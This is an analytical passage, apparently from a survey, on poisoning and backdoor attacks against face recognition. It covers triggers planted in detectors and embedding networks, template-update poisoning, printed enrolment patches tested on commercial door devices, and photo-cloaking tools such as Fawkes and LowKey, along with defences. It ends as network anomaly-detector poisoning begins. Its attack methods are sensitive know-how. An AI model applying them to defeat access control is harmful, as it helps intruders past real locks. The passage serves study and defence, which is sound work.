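The table also shows that a clean embedding network largely stops telling people apart when their faces have stripes, because the stripes cover so much of the face. In the test of the poisoned liveness check, where the embedding network was clean, 89.6% of pairs of different people matched when both faces had stripes. Poisoning the embedding network raised this only to 95.3%.

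The same comparison is possible for all five embedding networks. The figures below give the percentage of pairs of different people that matched in systems with the same detector and liveness check design as before. The figures for clean networks come from the tests on fake faces, and those for poisoned networks come from the tests on live faces. The two tests also used patches of slightly different sizes, so small differences between the figures mean little.

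| Embedding network | Patch, clean | Patch, poisoned | Stripes, clean | Stripes, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 4.6 | 97.5 | 66.6 | 96.1 |
| IRSE50 | 0.5 | 95.6 | 21.0 | 48.0 |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 95.3 |
| ResNet50 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 64.7 | 95.6 |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 95.7 |

The patch results are good evidence that poisoned data can put a backdoor into an open-set matcher, since hardly any pairs match without the poison and nearly all match with it. The stripe results are much weaker evidence. For RobFaceNet, the poison added nothing measurable, and stripes could have had a survival rate of about 70% without any poisoned component. Stripes are also hard to wear. The team added them to the pictures digitally and reports no result for a live person with stripes across the whole face.

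The clean patch column also shows that these matchers were lax. About 3% of pairs of strangers matched in the MobileFaceNet system, roughly 30,000 times the default rate of one in a million in NIST's test of 1:1 matchers. A stricter threshold would require the faces with the trigger to lie closer together. Since the patch brought almost every pair together, it might well still work at a stricter threshold, but the survival rates don't show whether it would.

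### A liveness check that turns away live people

In the system with no poisoned component, the liveness check rejected 96.0% of live faces without a trigger, so a legitimate user would need about 25 attempts on average to get past it. The appendix shows that unpoisoned liveness checks rejected between 84% and 96% of clean live faces in all 20 systems. When the team tested the same two liveness networks separately, their equal error rates, measured at the setting where a check rejects live faces as often as it accepts fakes, were only 2.8% and 4.5%. Something evidently went wrong when the team assembled the systems, perhaps in the way they cropped the faces, but the paper does not discuss it.

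This distorts the survival rates in both directions. Someone wearing a patch at the door is alive, so a working liveness check should pass most such people unless it mistakes the patch for a sign of fakery. This one passed only 20.5% of them, which almost entirely explains the patch's survival rate of 19.8%. If the check had passed 95%, the survival rate would have been 0.990 × 0.95 × 0.978, or about 92%. Le Roux and colleagues call the liveness check a significant bottleneck for the attacker, but in these systems it let through an even smaller share of the staff.

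The 93.4% for the landmark attack is probably too high for the same reason. AENet passed 97.6% of striped, crooked faces and only 4% of ordinary ones, when a liveness check should do the opposite. The attack's survival rate was between 82% and 94% in the ten systems that used AENet. It was between 0.7% and 1.6% in the ten that used the other liveness check, MobileNetV2, because that network rejected nearly all the crooked faces. Whether a poisoned detector lets an attacker through therefore depends almost entirely on which liveness check the supplier chose.

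The team also got an odd result when they put a face quality filter, which discards blurred or badly lit pictures, in front of the liveness check. The survival rate for the patch rose from 19.8% to 51.3%, because the liveness check now passed 59.4% of the faces that reached it. The rate for stripes fell from 71.3% to 29.8%. An extra safeguard would be unlikely to help an intruder in a system that works properly, so the rise for the patch is another reason to distrust the exact percentages.

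### A beige sticky note

Le Roux and colleagues also tried physical triggers in front of a webcam. For the face generation attack, they printed the patterns on white paper. The survival rate was above 95% when the insider enrolled and the intruder returned with the same pattern. The attack's weak point is that the insider has to enrol a piece of paper as a face, which might work with a phone app but probably not with a receptionist watching. The landmark attack was unreliable on camera. The detector flickered between the true and false positions of the eyes and mouth, and the team didn't compute a survival rate.

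The researchers used an ordinary beige sticky note as the trigger for the embedding network. They photographed it 20 times, held in a hand at different angles, and pasted the cropped notes into training pictures with random variations so that the network would recognise the note under different conditions. In digital tests, every pair of faces with the note matched. They then photographed ten people nine times over two days, which gave somewhat more than 50 pairs per day, and ran the pictures through a complete system with MobileNetV1, AENet and MobileFaceNet.

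The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The team attributes the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant because an intruder would normally arrive some time after the insider had enrolled. With a 20% chance per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 67% of the time, but attempts made a minute apart share the same lighting and stored template, so the real chance is probably lower.

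The test is small, and the pairs are not independent because they come from only ten people. Its one advantage over the large benchmark is that the liveness check must have worked much better on these webcam pictures. A survival rate of 70% would be impossible if the check had rejected nearly every live face.

The note failed to set off the backdoor when a hand covered two or more of its sides, or when somebody crossed it out, drew a large circle on it or squeezed it so that the light fell unevenly. The network seems to have learned to detect clean edges and a large beige area. The reported tests do not show how often other beige objects, such as an envelope or a badge holder, would set off the backdoor by accident.

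### Removing the people whom the network learns too quickly

A trigger is usually easier to learn than a face. When the team trained poisoned networks from scratch, pairs of faces with the trigger began to match earlier than pairs of pictures of the same person did. Le Roux and colleagues built a defence on this, called early identity pruning:

1. During training, the program records how often the network gives the right name to the pictures of each person in the collection.
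2. After 500 batches, it deletes all the pictures of the person whom the network names most accurately, and resets the counts.
3. It repeats this every 500 batches until it has removed ten people.

If the poison is under Bob's name, most of Bob's pictures contain the same simple pattern, and Bob soon becomes the easiest person to name. The program deletes him, and the network then forgets the backdoor. This worked on all five embedding networks, and the attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000. Nine innocent people also disappear from the collection, but among thousands they made no noticeable difference to the accuracy of the finished network. (The printed pseudocode deletes the person with the lowest accuracy, which must be a slip, since the text describes the opposite.)

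The defence has not been tested against the form of the attack that succeeded. The team observed the early learning in networks trained from scratch, but the backdoored networks in their main experiments started from clean, fully trained ones. A fully trained network already identifies nearly everyone correctly, so Bob might not stand out. An attacker who knows about the pruning could also spread the poisoned data across more than ten people, provided each share is large enough for the network to learn.

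Le Roux and colleagues also recommend a large collection with a limit on the number of pictures per person. With a million pictures and a limit of 100 per person, an attacker who controlled every picture of Bob would reach a poison rate of only 0.0001, at which the patch attack failed. The limit is easy to apply and requires no knowledge of the trigger. Like the pruning, it depends on the poison being concentrated under one name.

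### Comparing two networks

Neither measure helps a buyer who receives a finished network and never sees the training data. The buyer also faces attackers who don't need to poison that data. The attacker in *FIDA* (2026) adds a backdoor to a clean face network by training it further before passing it on. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes simple changes to a network's weights that make it err only on specific people. In a thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) notes that researchers working on detecting them have paid little or no attention to open-set systems.

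For such systems, Unnervik and three colleagues proposed model pairing, which runs every face through two networks. Independently trained networks give the same face different embeddings, so the developer first uses ordinary faces to work out a conversion from one network's embeddings to the other's. After conversion, the two embeddings of an ordinary face should lie close together. If an intruder wears a trigger that only one network has learned, that network places the face in the region for the trigger, while the other still places it according to the wearer's own features. The system can refuse entry whenever the distance between the embeddings is too large, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

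The method worked against one-to-one backdoors, which make one particular attacker match one particular victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this. They also object that it requires at least one network known to be clean, and that running several networks at once may be too much for a deployed system. Buying from two suppliers would not guarantee a clean network, since both may have trained on the same poisoned dataset, and their networks could then respond to the trigger in the same way. The method might also miss the stripes, which make strangers look alike even to a clean network.

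## Poisoning the stored face template instead of the network

An attacker can poison a face recognition lock even if the supplier trained its network entirely on clean photographs. The lock compares each visitor with a stored template, and some systems keep updating that template long after the network is trained. An attacker who gets suitable pictures into the template doesn't need to alter the network or its training data.

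### Why templates change

People age, grow beards and start wearing glasses, and the lighting at a door camera can differ from the lighting at enrolment. *Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a review of the field, gives such changes as the reason for updating the stored template over time. Orru writes in a doctoral thesis that deep networks have not removed this need, and warns that updating can add impostors' face data to the template.

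The usual method is self-update. When a new picture matches well enough, the system treats it as a picture of the user and adds it to the template. Every successful unlock can then supply training data, labeled by the matcher itself.

The poisoning of face templates goes back to 2012, when Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, attacked a system that stores the average *c* of a user's pictures. A new picture *x* changes the template only if it is close enough,

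$$\|x-c\|\le\tau,$$

and the template then becomes

$$c'=c+\frac{x-c}{n}.$$

Here τ is the threshold, written as a distance, and *n* is the number of pictures in the average, including the new one. Some systems keep every picture, so *n* grows and each new picture counts for less. Others hold *n* fixed, so old pictures gradually lose weight in the average. A designer can also set a stricter threshold for updating the template than for opening the door.

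### Seven pictures on a line

Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is a single number. The user's ten enrolment pictures average 0, and the threshold is 1 for both granting access and updating the template. The attacker's face lies at 1.5, so the system rejects it. With a disguise, the attacker can move their face to any point on the number line. Each time, they choose the point closest to their own face that the system will still accept.

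| Picture | Position | Template afterwards | Distance to the attacker's bare face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

After seven pictures, the attacker can get in without the disguise. The real user, still at 0, is only 0.51 from the template and notices nothing.

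The number of pictures the attacker needs depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the template has to travel twice as far in steps half as long, which takes 68 pictures, and the system would start rejecting the real user after the nineteenth. In general, moving the template a distance *D* takes roughly *n*(e<sup>*D*/τ</sup> − 1) pictures when the system keeps every picture, and *nD*/τ when it holds *n* fixed, where *n* is now the number of enrolment pictures and τ is the step distance. (Biggio and colleagues print the matching threshold where τ belongs.) With *n* fixed at ten, the two attacks above need only 5 and 20 pictures, so a system that adapts faster is also easier to poison.

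Unlocks by the real user slow the attack. If the user had already unlocked the door 90 times, with pictures averaging 0, the attacker would need 66 pictures instead of seven. This protection disappears if the matcher compares a face with the nearest stored picture instead of the average. The attacker then needs only one picture, because their first, at 1.00, is 0.5 from their bare face.

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on webcam photographs of 40 people, using an older recognition method without a neural network. Their attacker knew the whole system and held printed faces up to the camera. With *n* fixed at ten, five accepted pictures raised the attacker's chance of passing as the victim from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. Ten raised it to nearly 50% for most victims, and by then the system also rejected many of the real users much more often. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks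 to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to several templates per person, other matchers and attackers who know less.

### Glasses recomputed at every step

Anyone who can fool a camera with printed pictures could simply print the victim's face and get in at once. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, raise this objection to the earlier work and give their attacker less power. This attacker has one photograph of the victim, doesn't know the stored template, and can only stand in front of the camera wearing coloured glasses. The attack goes as follows:

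1. A program computes a pattern for the glasses that leaves the attacker's embedding where it was.
2. It then changes the pattern little by little until the embedding approaches that of the victim's photograph, and saves every version on the way.
3. The attacker wears a version close enough to the victim to be accepted, and the system adds the picture to the template.
4. As the template shifts, the attacker moves to versions closer to their own face, and eventually needs no glasses.

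Guessing which version the system will accept is difficult, since repeated failures may lock the device or raise suspicion. The attacker therefore rehearses on other people's templates and notes which versions usually pass. With only ten rehearsal pairs, a version chosen this way passed about 80% of the time.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three public networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on pictures of 500 people from the test set of VGGFace2, a large face collection. They used 100 people to set the thresholds and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from the rest. Each victim enrolled with ten pictures, and the system kept every picture it accepted. An attack counted as successful once the matcher accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the success rate in percent after one, three and ten attempts, counting rejected attempts.

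| Network | Average, 1 | Average, 3 | Average, 10 | Nearest picture, 1 | Nearest picture, 3 | Nearest picture, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1 | 9 | 77 | 40 | 93 | 95 |
| VGG16 | 4 | 19 | 85 | 61 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 20 | 97 | 38 | 95 | 96 |

Matching against the nearest picture is far more dangerous than matching against the average. Giving recent pictures more weight in the average also helps the attacker, and raised the success rate of three attempts to between 55% and 86%.

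These attackers knew the network. When they instead computed the glasses on a different network, ten attempts succeeded 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the networks and the matcher. Most failures came at the start, because the system never accepted any version of the glasses. Even then, the attackers had the advantage of being able to rehearse on the target system.

The real user's rejection rate hardly changed, and geometry probably explains much of this. FaceNet accepted faces within 0.96 of the template, and unrelated embeddings of length one lie about 1.4 apart, so a template halfway between two people is about 0.7 from each and matches both. In the 2013 experiments, by contrast, the system rejected the real user over 90% of the time after ten poisoned pictures, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. That system had started from five enrolment pictures and discarded old ones. A victim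 locked out like that would enrol again, which would erase the poison.

The reported success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a real door. Lovisotto and colleagues set each threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects users, which was between 0.9% and 3.0% of the time. NIST's default of one false acceptance in a million is thousands of times stricter, and a stricter threshold would force the attacker to take smaller steps. The researchers also added the glasses to existing photographs digitally, so nobody wore a pair in front of a camera or faced a liveness check. The victim never unlocked the device during the attack, although doing so would have moved an averaged template back toward the victim's own face.

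### Watching the direction of updates

Poisoned pictures all pull the template towards the same person, while honest ones should pull it in varied directions. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. For each accepted picture, the system computes the direction from the template's centre to the picture, then the cosine of the angle between that direction and the previous one. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, two honest updates might point along (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3), which gives a cosine of 0, while two poisoned updates might point along (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), which gives about 0.99. If the cosine exceeds a set limit, the system removes the pictures from the template.

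The detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned picture, when the matcher still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced pictures. At the chosen limit, the detector also wrongly flagged between 5.4% and 7.9% of more than a million honest updates, depending on the network. The rate was higher for honest users whose appearance changed in a consistent way, at between 11% and 15% for those wearing glasses or sunglasses. Template updating is meant for people such as those who have just started to wear glasses, but the detector would refuse about one in eight of their updates.

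The 99% figure doesn't account for attacks that succeed with the first poisoned picture, since the detector needs two updates to compare. Against the nearest-picture matcher, a single poisoned picture succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time. The test also used unbroken runs of poisoned pictures. If the owner unlocks the device between two attempts, the detector compares each poisoned picture with a genuine one, and the cosine may stay low.

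A simpler defense is to ask for a second proof of identity before each template update. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Microsoft's Windows Hello, which asked users to enter their PIN or password first. This stops an attacker who has only a pair of glasses, but it is somewhat inconvenient for users.

### Updating in current phones

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition system, adds to its stored data. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new embedding if its quality is sufficient, but only for a limited number of further matches. After a near miss, it takes another picture and adds it to the stored data if the user immediately enters the passcode. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or when the user stops matching it.

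Lovisotto and colleagues compared Face ID to their own test system, which kept every accepted picture for good. By Apple's current description, data added later expires, so an attacker would have to renew the poison. Face ID also uses infrared and depth images, and none of these experiments tested coloured glasses against those. The passcode route works only for people who know the passcode and could unlock the phone anyway, though a sibling who borrows the phone and knows the code might get added by accident.

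Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* explains that Face Unlock on Pixel phones also uses later face images to update the stored model, but gives no threshold or expiry rule. Samsung advises people who often wear glasses, makeup or hats to register an alternative appearance manually. None of these pages covers locks on buildings.

### One crafted picture in a user's own classifier

A system can train a small classifier for each user on top of the finished network instead of averaging pictures. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) poisoned such a classifier with a single crafted image, and in the most successful cases the authentication error rose above 50%. That could mean the system rejected its owner or accepted strangers, and only the second error would let an intruder through a door.

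*Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (Garofalo, 2018), a master's thesis on the same attack, shows that most of the errors were strangers being accepted. Its error rates also include rejections of the real user. In the attack's most successful setting, the classifier had learned one person's face from 30 pictures and made errors on 3% of test pictures. Adding a stranger's embedding under the user's name raised this to 11%, and optimising that embedding raised it to 58%. On the separate pictures used for the optimisation, the poisoned classifier accepted 66% of the strangers' pictures.

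This was the best result from five groups of strangers, and the average error was 40%. With 90 training pictures instead of 30, the average fell to 15%, and with a stricter classifier as well, it fell below 2%, close to the rate without poison. The 58% came from inserting an embedding's numbers directly, without an image. To make a real image, a program adjusted an ordinary photograph of the user until its embedding approached the desired one. In a test with a weaker poison, the image caused 21% errors, compared with 23% for the numbers alone.

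The attacker had to know the user's training pictures and the classifier's settings, and had to get the image into the training set. Garofalo concedes that this last assumption is unrealistic. A self-updating system would probably reject the image, because its embedding resembles a stranger's. The attack also maximised errors in general, so it would not necessarily let the attacker in.

### A printed pattern worn at registration

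An insider can poison a template at enrolment, before the system updates it. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Jiahao Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which the insider registers while wearing a printed patch, and other people later wear the same patch to pass as the insider. The earlier insider experiments relied on a network that had learned a trigger from poisoned data, but this attack changes neither the training data nor the network the supplier delivered.

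The attack works because face networks rely heavily on a small part of the face, mainly the eyes and nose. Covering that part already makes different people's embeddings more similar. The researchers cover it with a patch whose pattern is computed to bring the insider's embedding as close as possible to those of many other people when they all wear the patch. They don't need photographs of the intruders. A patch over the eyes worked best.

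In digital tests, the researchers computed patches on one network and tried them on five others. With good training pictures, 92% to almost 100% of strangers matched the insider, compared with under 1% without the patch. An ordinary evasion patch, which only the intruder wears, worked much less often on the same five networks (0.2% to 85%), because making one patched face resemble a bare one is harder than matching two patched faces.

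Five volunteers then acted as insiders and five others as intruders, which gave 25 pairs. When both sides wore printed patches in front of a camera, 24 pairs passed on the commercial services of ArcSoft and Face++, 14 on Alibaba's, eight on Tencent's and two on Huawei's. The researchers also tested three face recognition devices with liveness checks. Intruders had up to three tries and had to match the right insider among the five enrolled. They succeeded in 13 of the 25 pairs on SenseTime's device, all 25 on Hikvision's and five on MoreDian's. An ordinary face mask, which the manufacturers say these devices support, hides most of the face that the patch leaves exposed. When intruders wore one as well, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device.

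These tests had only ten volunteers, but they used commercial products and real prints, so they are stronger evidence about door access systems than the simulated glasses are. The attack depends on an insider who can register in disguise. User surveys reported by the researchers suggest that enrolment is rarely supervised, and some systems let people upload or replace their own photographs.

Retraining the network did not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned one network to distinguish between faces even when all of them carried the same disturbance. The similarity between patched faces fell at first, but ordinary accuracy then collapsed and the similarity rose again. They advise suppliers to check for patches and liveness at enrolment and to ask people to remove face masks at the door. Staff taking the enrolment photograph would notice a printed patch across someone's eyes.

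## Altering one's own photographs to avoid being recognised

Some people poison face data to protect themselves. If a recogniser's stored picture of Alice gives an embedding far from that of her real face, the recogniser can't identify her in a street photograph, which is useful to her if she never agreed to be in the database. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this purpose, built in response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had gathered more than three billion photographs from the web to identify strangers. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool with the same aim. People run either tool on their photographs before posting them. The altered photographs still show the person named, so this is clean-label poisoning. They may later be used to train a classifier or, in an open-set system, as templates.

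### Moving the stored face

Fawkes first searches a public collection for a person whose embeddings are very unlike the user's. For each of the user's photographs *x*, it takes a photograph *x*<sub>T</sub> of this other person and looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\|+\lambda\,\max(|\delta|-\rho,\,0).$$

Here Φ is a face network that turns a picture into an embedding. The first term is the distance between the altered photograph's embedding and the other person's. In the second term, |δ| measures how different the altered photograph looks from the original, and ρ is the largest difference allowed. The term is zero within that limit and grows beyond it at a rate set by λ. The method resembles feature collision, but the user alters every photograph they post and wants the recogniser to fail on any future picture of them.

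Suppose Alice's real face has the embedding (1, 0) and her altered photographs all lie at (−0.6, 0.8). When a camera photographs her, the squared distance to her entry in the database is 3.2, while the squared distance to Bob's, at (0.28, 0.96), is 1.44. A system that always picks the nearest person identifies her as Bob, while one with a threshold of 1.1 finds no match.

LowKey alters a photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original embedding, rather than towards another person's. It computes the change using four networks at once, and includes the face detection, cropping and resizing that a recogniser would perform. It does this both with and without blurring the picture, and subtracts a penalty for visible damage from the objective it maximises.

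### How well the tools worked for their authors

Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of unaltered test photographs that the recogniser failed to identify. Protection was 100% when the user and the recogniser's operator had the same network. The photo alterations had less effect when the networks differed, but protection reached 95% to 100% when the team computed the alterations on networks hardened by adversarial training.

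They also tried three commercial services, using pictures of one of the authors. They uploaded 50 altered photographs and tested 32 unaltered ones. With the hardened networks, protection was 100% on all three services. With the ordinary networks, it was 100% on Microsoft Azure Face, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++.

Cherepanova and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 100 of 530 celebrities altered their photographs. When testing Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of other people to the database. The table gives the percentage of new photographs of those 100 celebrities that each service recognised, either as the best match or among the best 50.

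| Service | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, best 50 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse here than in the Fawkes paper's own test. One possible reason is that Amazon's service normally reports a match only above a similarity threshold, and an altered photograph can fall below that threshold while still being the closest one in the database.

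LowKey worked less well on large pictures. In a test on full-size photographs of ten people, Amazon's system still ranked the right person first 11% of the time and among the top 50 matches 32.5% of the time. At LowKey's lightest setting, those figures were 63% and 94.5%. Stronger protection also changes the picture visibly. Cherepanova and colleagues found noticeable moustache-like marks from Fawkes and spots on the skin from LowKey.

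Fawkes's protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's pictures in the training data were unaltered. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account with pictures of somebody else, altered so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's real face. When the user knew the operator's network, this kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's pictures were unaltered.

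### Training on the tool's own output

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no tool for altering photographs can prevent recognition for long. They used photographs of 530 celebrities from the FaceScrub dataset and, for one celebrity at a time, altered every picture that the operator of a recognition system would collect. The system then matched each new, unaltered photograph to the person with the most similar stored picture. An ordinary network failed on 55% to 77% of the protected celebrities' photographs, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for everyone else.

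An operator can download the tools too. The researchers ran them on photographs of up to 265 other celebrities, then fine-tuned the network to give each person's altered and unaltered pictures the same name. Afterwards, its error rate for people who used the tools was no higher than for the average person. The network had not trained on the protected celebrity's pictures, so it had learned to ignore this kind of change on any face. The method also worked on a second collection, PubFig. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the changes in a photograph cannot be adapted to the new network after the photograph is posted.

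Operators can also look for altered pictures and discard them. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people found 99.8% of the altered photographs of 20 others, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged had been altered. Discarding the altered photographs leaves any unaltered ones of the same person, and even one of these greatly weakened the protection. A tool that used secret random choices for each user might prevent operators from learning from their own copies of the tool, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call its design an open problem.

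### Waiting for a better network

An operator who knows nothing about the tools can keep the photographs and apply a later network to them. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one network, the one it used to compute its changes. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled its target network every time and several other established ones much of the time, but it failed against MagFace, a newer face network, and against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace, but the fine-tuned CLIP misidentified only 16% of the photographs protected with LowKey, about twice its usual error rate.

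These results are weaker evidence for waiting than they seem. CLIP came out in January 2021, the same month as LowKey, and MagFace in March, so both existed before Fawkes 1.0. The tests mainly show that the tools fail against networks they weren't designed to counter.

In an ImageNet experiment covering a longer period, researchers altered pictures to fool four networks that were current in 2015, then tested the pictures on later networks. The changes still reduced accuracy after five years, but by much less. A network from December 2015 correctly classified 8% of the altered pictures, compared with 76% of the originals. A network from October 2020 correctly classified 57% of the altered pictures and 83% of the originals.

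Updating Fawkes doesn't protect photographs that are already online. Version 1.0 had fooled one network every time, but when a celebrity altered half their pictures with the first version and half with version 1.0, the same network got only 6% of new photographs wrong.

A network that resists altered photographs may be slightly less accurate on ordinary ones, which could discourage operators from using it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running the more accurate network first and using the resistant one only when the first network's confidence was low.

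### Who has to commit first

The user has to choose the alteration before the operator chooses the network, and can't change it once the operator has saved the picture. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, reduces the operator's options to "just wait" and "train a better model" in his slides for *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS*. He also notes that for every network, some altered picture fools it, but the user needs a single altered picture that fools every network, including ones nobody has built yet.

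Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, the user posts new pictures and the operator saves them. Once the operator has a network that resists all the alterations made up to some date, they can ignore any pictures posted after it. Faces change slowly, so the old pictures stay useful for years. Many people also have photographs online from before the tools existed, which no future tool can protect. The researchers conclude that only legislation can help, and warn that the tools may persuade cautious people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

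In evasion, unlike in poisoning, the person avoiding recognition can act after the operator has deployed the network. Somebody who wears a pattern in front of a camera can design it then, and change it when the operator updates the network.

### What the authors of Fawkes replied

Shan and colleagues conceded in their original paper that Fawkes was not future-proof. Ben Zhao, a member of the team, told his department's news site, UChicago CS, that he expected countermeasures in the short term but a lasting role for such tools. In early 2021, the team found signs that Microsoft had trained its service against Fawkes and changed the tool in response, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. Version 1.0 used newer networks and chose among them at random (Softpedia, *What's new in Fawkes 1.0*, 2023). A University of Chicago page calls the exchange with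 Microsoft a "cat-and-mouse arms race". But an update protects only the photographs that people alter afterwards, and people had already downloaded Fawkes about 500,000 times by April 2021.

Wenger, Shan, Zheng and Zhao (2021), who all helped develop Fawkes, came close to accepting the criticism in their survey of such tools, *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*. They write that no existing tool gives lasting protection, and that an operator who keeps adapting may always defeat tools that corrupt the database. They still consider the approach promising if somebody could alter all of a person's pictures consistently, and suggest that social media platforms do it for their users. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether temporary protection is worth having.

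### Protections from 2025 and 2026

*Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) is about a different kind of alteration, which gives the network an easy pattern to learn instead of the face. Earlier methods of this kind worked well when the network trained on the whole posted picture. But a real operator crops the picture to the face and resizes it, which removes or blurs most of the pattern. In a test with 25 people, a network trained on cropped, unaltered photographs named 73% of new ones correctly. When the training photographs had been altered with the original version of the method, the figure was still 70%.

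Oh and colleagues simulate cropping and resizing when they compute the changes to a photograph. This puts 93% of the pattern's energy into coarse detail that survives resizing, compared with 33% without the simulation. The operator's accuracy fell to between 5% and 7%, compared with 4% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 21% when the photographs were compressed as JPEG files before the crop.

These results do not address the 2021 criticism. Each network in the test started from random weights and learned to name only the 25 people. An operator with an open-set matcher already has a network trained on other people's faces, and that network doesn't need to learn anything from the altered pictures. The researchers also did not test an operator who trains on the tool's output.

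Other recent tools use evasion, altering the picture to be identified and leaving the database alone. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) generate eight artificial portraits from one photograph and use them to compute a mask that the user can add to any picture. On average, six openly available networks failed to rank the right person first for 81% to 88% of the masked pictures. The mask could change selected pixels by up to 32 on a scale of 255, while the methods it outperformed were generally limited to 8, so part of its lead may come from making larger changes. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) project patterns onto the face itself. The patterns made every tested network much less accurate in simulation, and trials on people gave promising results.

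Altering photographs protects people less when the operator adds each recognised picture to the database. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a recogniser that starts with one photograph of a person and adds every picture it matches, which gives it more information about both the face and the alteration. Against this recogniser, an established tool that adds artificial makeup protected fewer than 20% of the pictures. Self-updating helps the operator here, although it also lets an intruder shift a door's template. Fan and colleagues' own tool makes each alteration different from the last, and they report more than a 40% increase in protection.

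### Attackers who need to succeed only once

An intruder has an easier task than somebody hiding from Clearview, because the intruder needs to succeed only once, while the person hiding must fool every new network. Suppose that a new network appears every year for ten years, and that altered photographs fool each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The user has a 35% chance of fooling all ten. An attacker whose poison works on each network with a probability of only 10% has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

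The attacker still has to alter the photographs before the supplier downloads them and chooses a network and training method. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet to attack a Google service whose design they didn't know, the trained model ranked the false label first in one of five training runs. One success in five would be useless for hiding a face for years, but it might be enough to open a door controlled by facial recognition.

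Waiting also helps a lock supplier much less than it helps Clearview. Clearview can use a better network next year to identify somebody from a photograph it saved today, but a better network can't undo a break-in. The supplier can't easily train on the attacker's output either, because a burglar has no reason to publish the tool that produced it. Carlini's slides accordingly list backdoors among the things poisoning can achieve, and protecting faces among those it can't.

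The Fawkes formula could help an intruder directly. If *x* is Alice's enrolment photograph and *x*<sub>T</sub> is a picture of the intruder, the altered photograph still looks like Alice but produces a template close to the intruder's. The intruder would have to get the photograph into a system that accepts uploads, and it would need to work only on the network in use at the time. Shan and colleagues did not test this. Bringing the template within a strict threshold of one particular face is also harder than moving it away from Alice's own. If the attack worked, the system would probably reject Alice until she enrolled again.

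## Anomaly detectors retrained on traffic an attacker can influence

An attacker can poison a network anomaly detector's training data just by sending packets, whereas poisoning a face database requires getting pictures into it. Operators retrain anomaly detectors often, some every week and some after every connection. Each retraining includes any traffic the attacker has sent since the last one that the detector didn't flag.

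### A detector for floods on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, attacked a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. Nelson's thesis (2010), *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the fullest account of the work. The team used six months of traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes and 15 links. Traffic can enter and leave at any node, which gives 144 routes. The detector should detect a sudden surge on one route, as happens in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle. However, it receives only the total traffic on each link every five minutes, and each link combines traffic from many routes.

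Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, who proposed the detector in 2004, relied on the fact that links tend to get busy together. A program takes each measurement *x*, a list with one total per link, and subtracts the average *c* of the training week. It finds the direction *v*<sub>1</sub> along which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. This is called principal component analysis. Abilene's list has 54 totals, counting both directions of every link and the traffic in and out of each node, but four directions account for most of the variation. The residual is what remains of a new measurement after the program removes the part that lies along the first *K* directions:

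$$r(x)=(x-c)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v_k\cdot(x-c)\big)\,v_k$$

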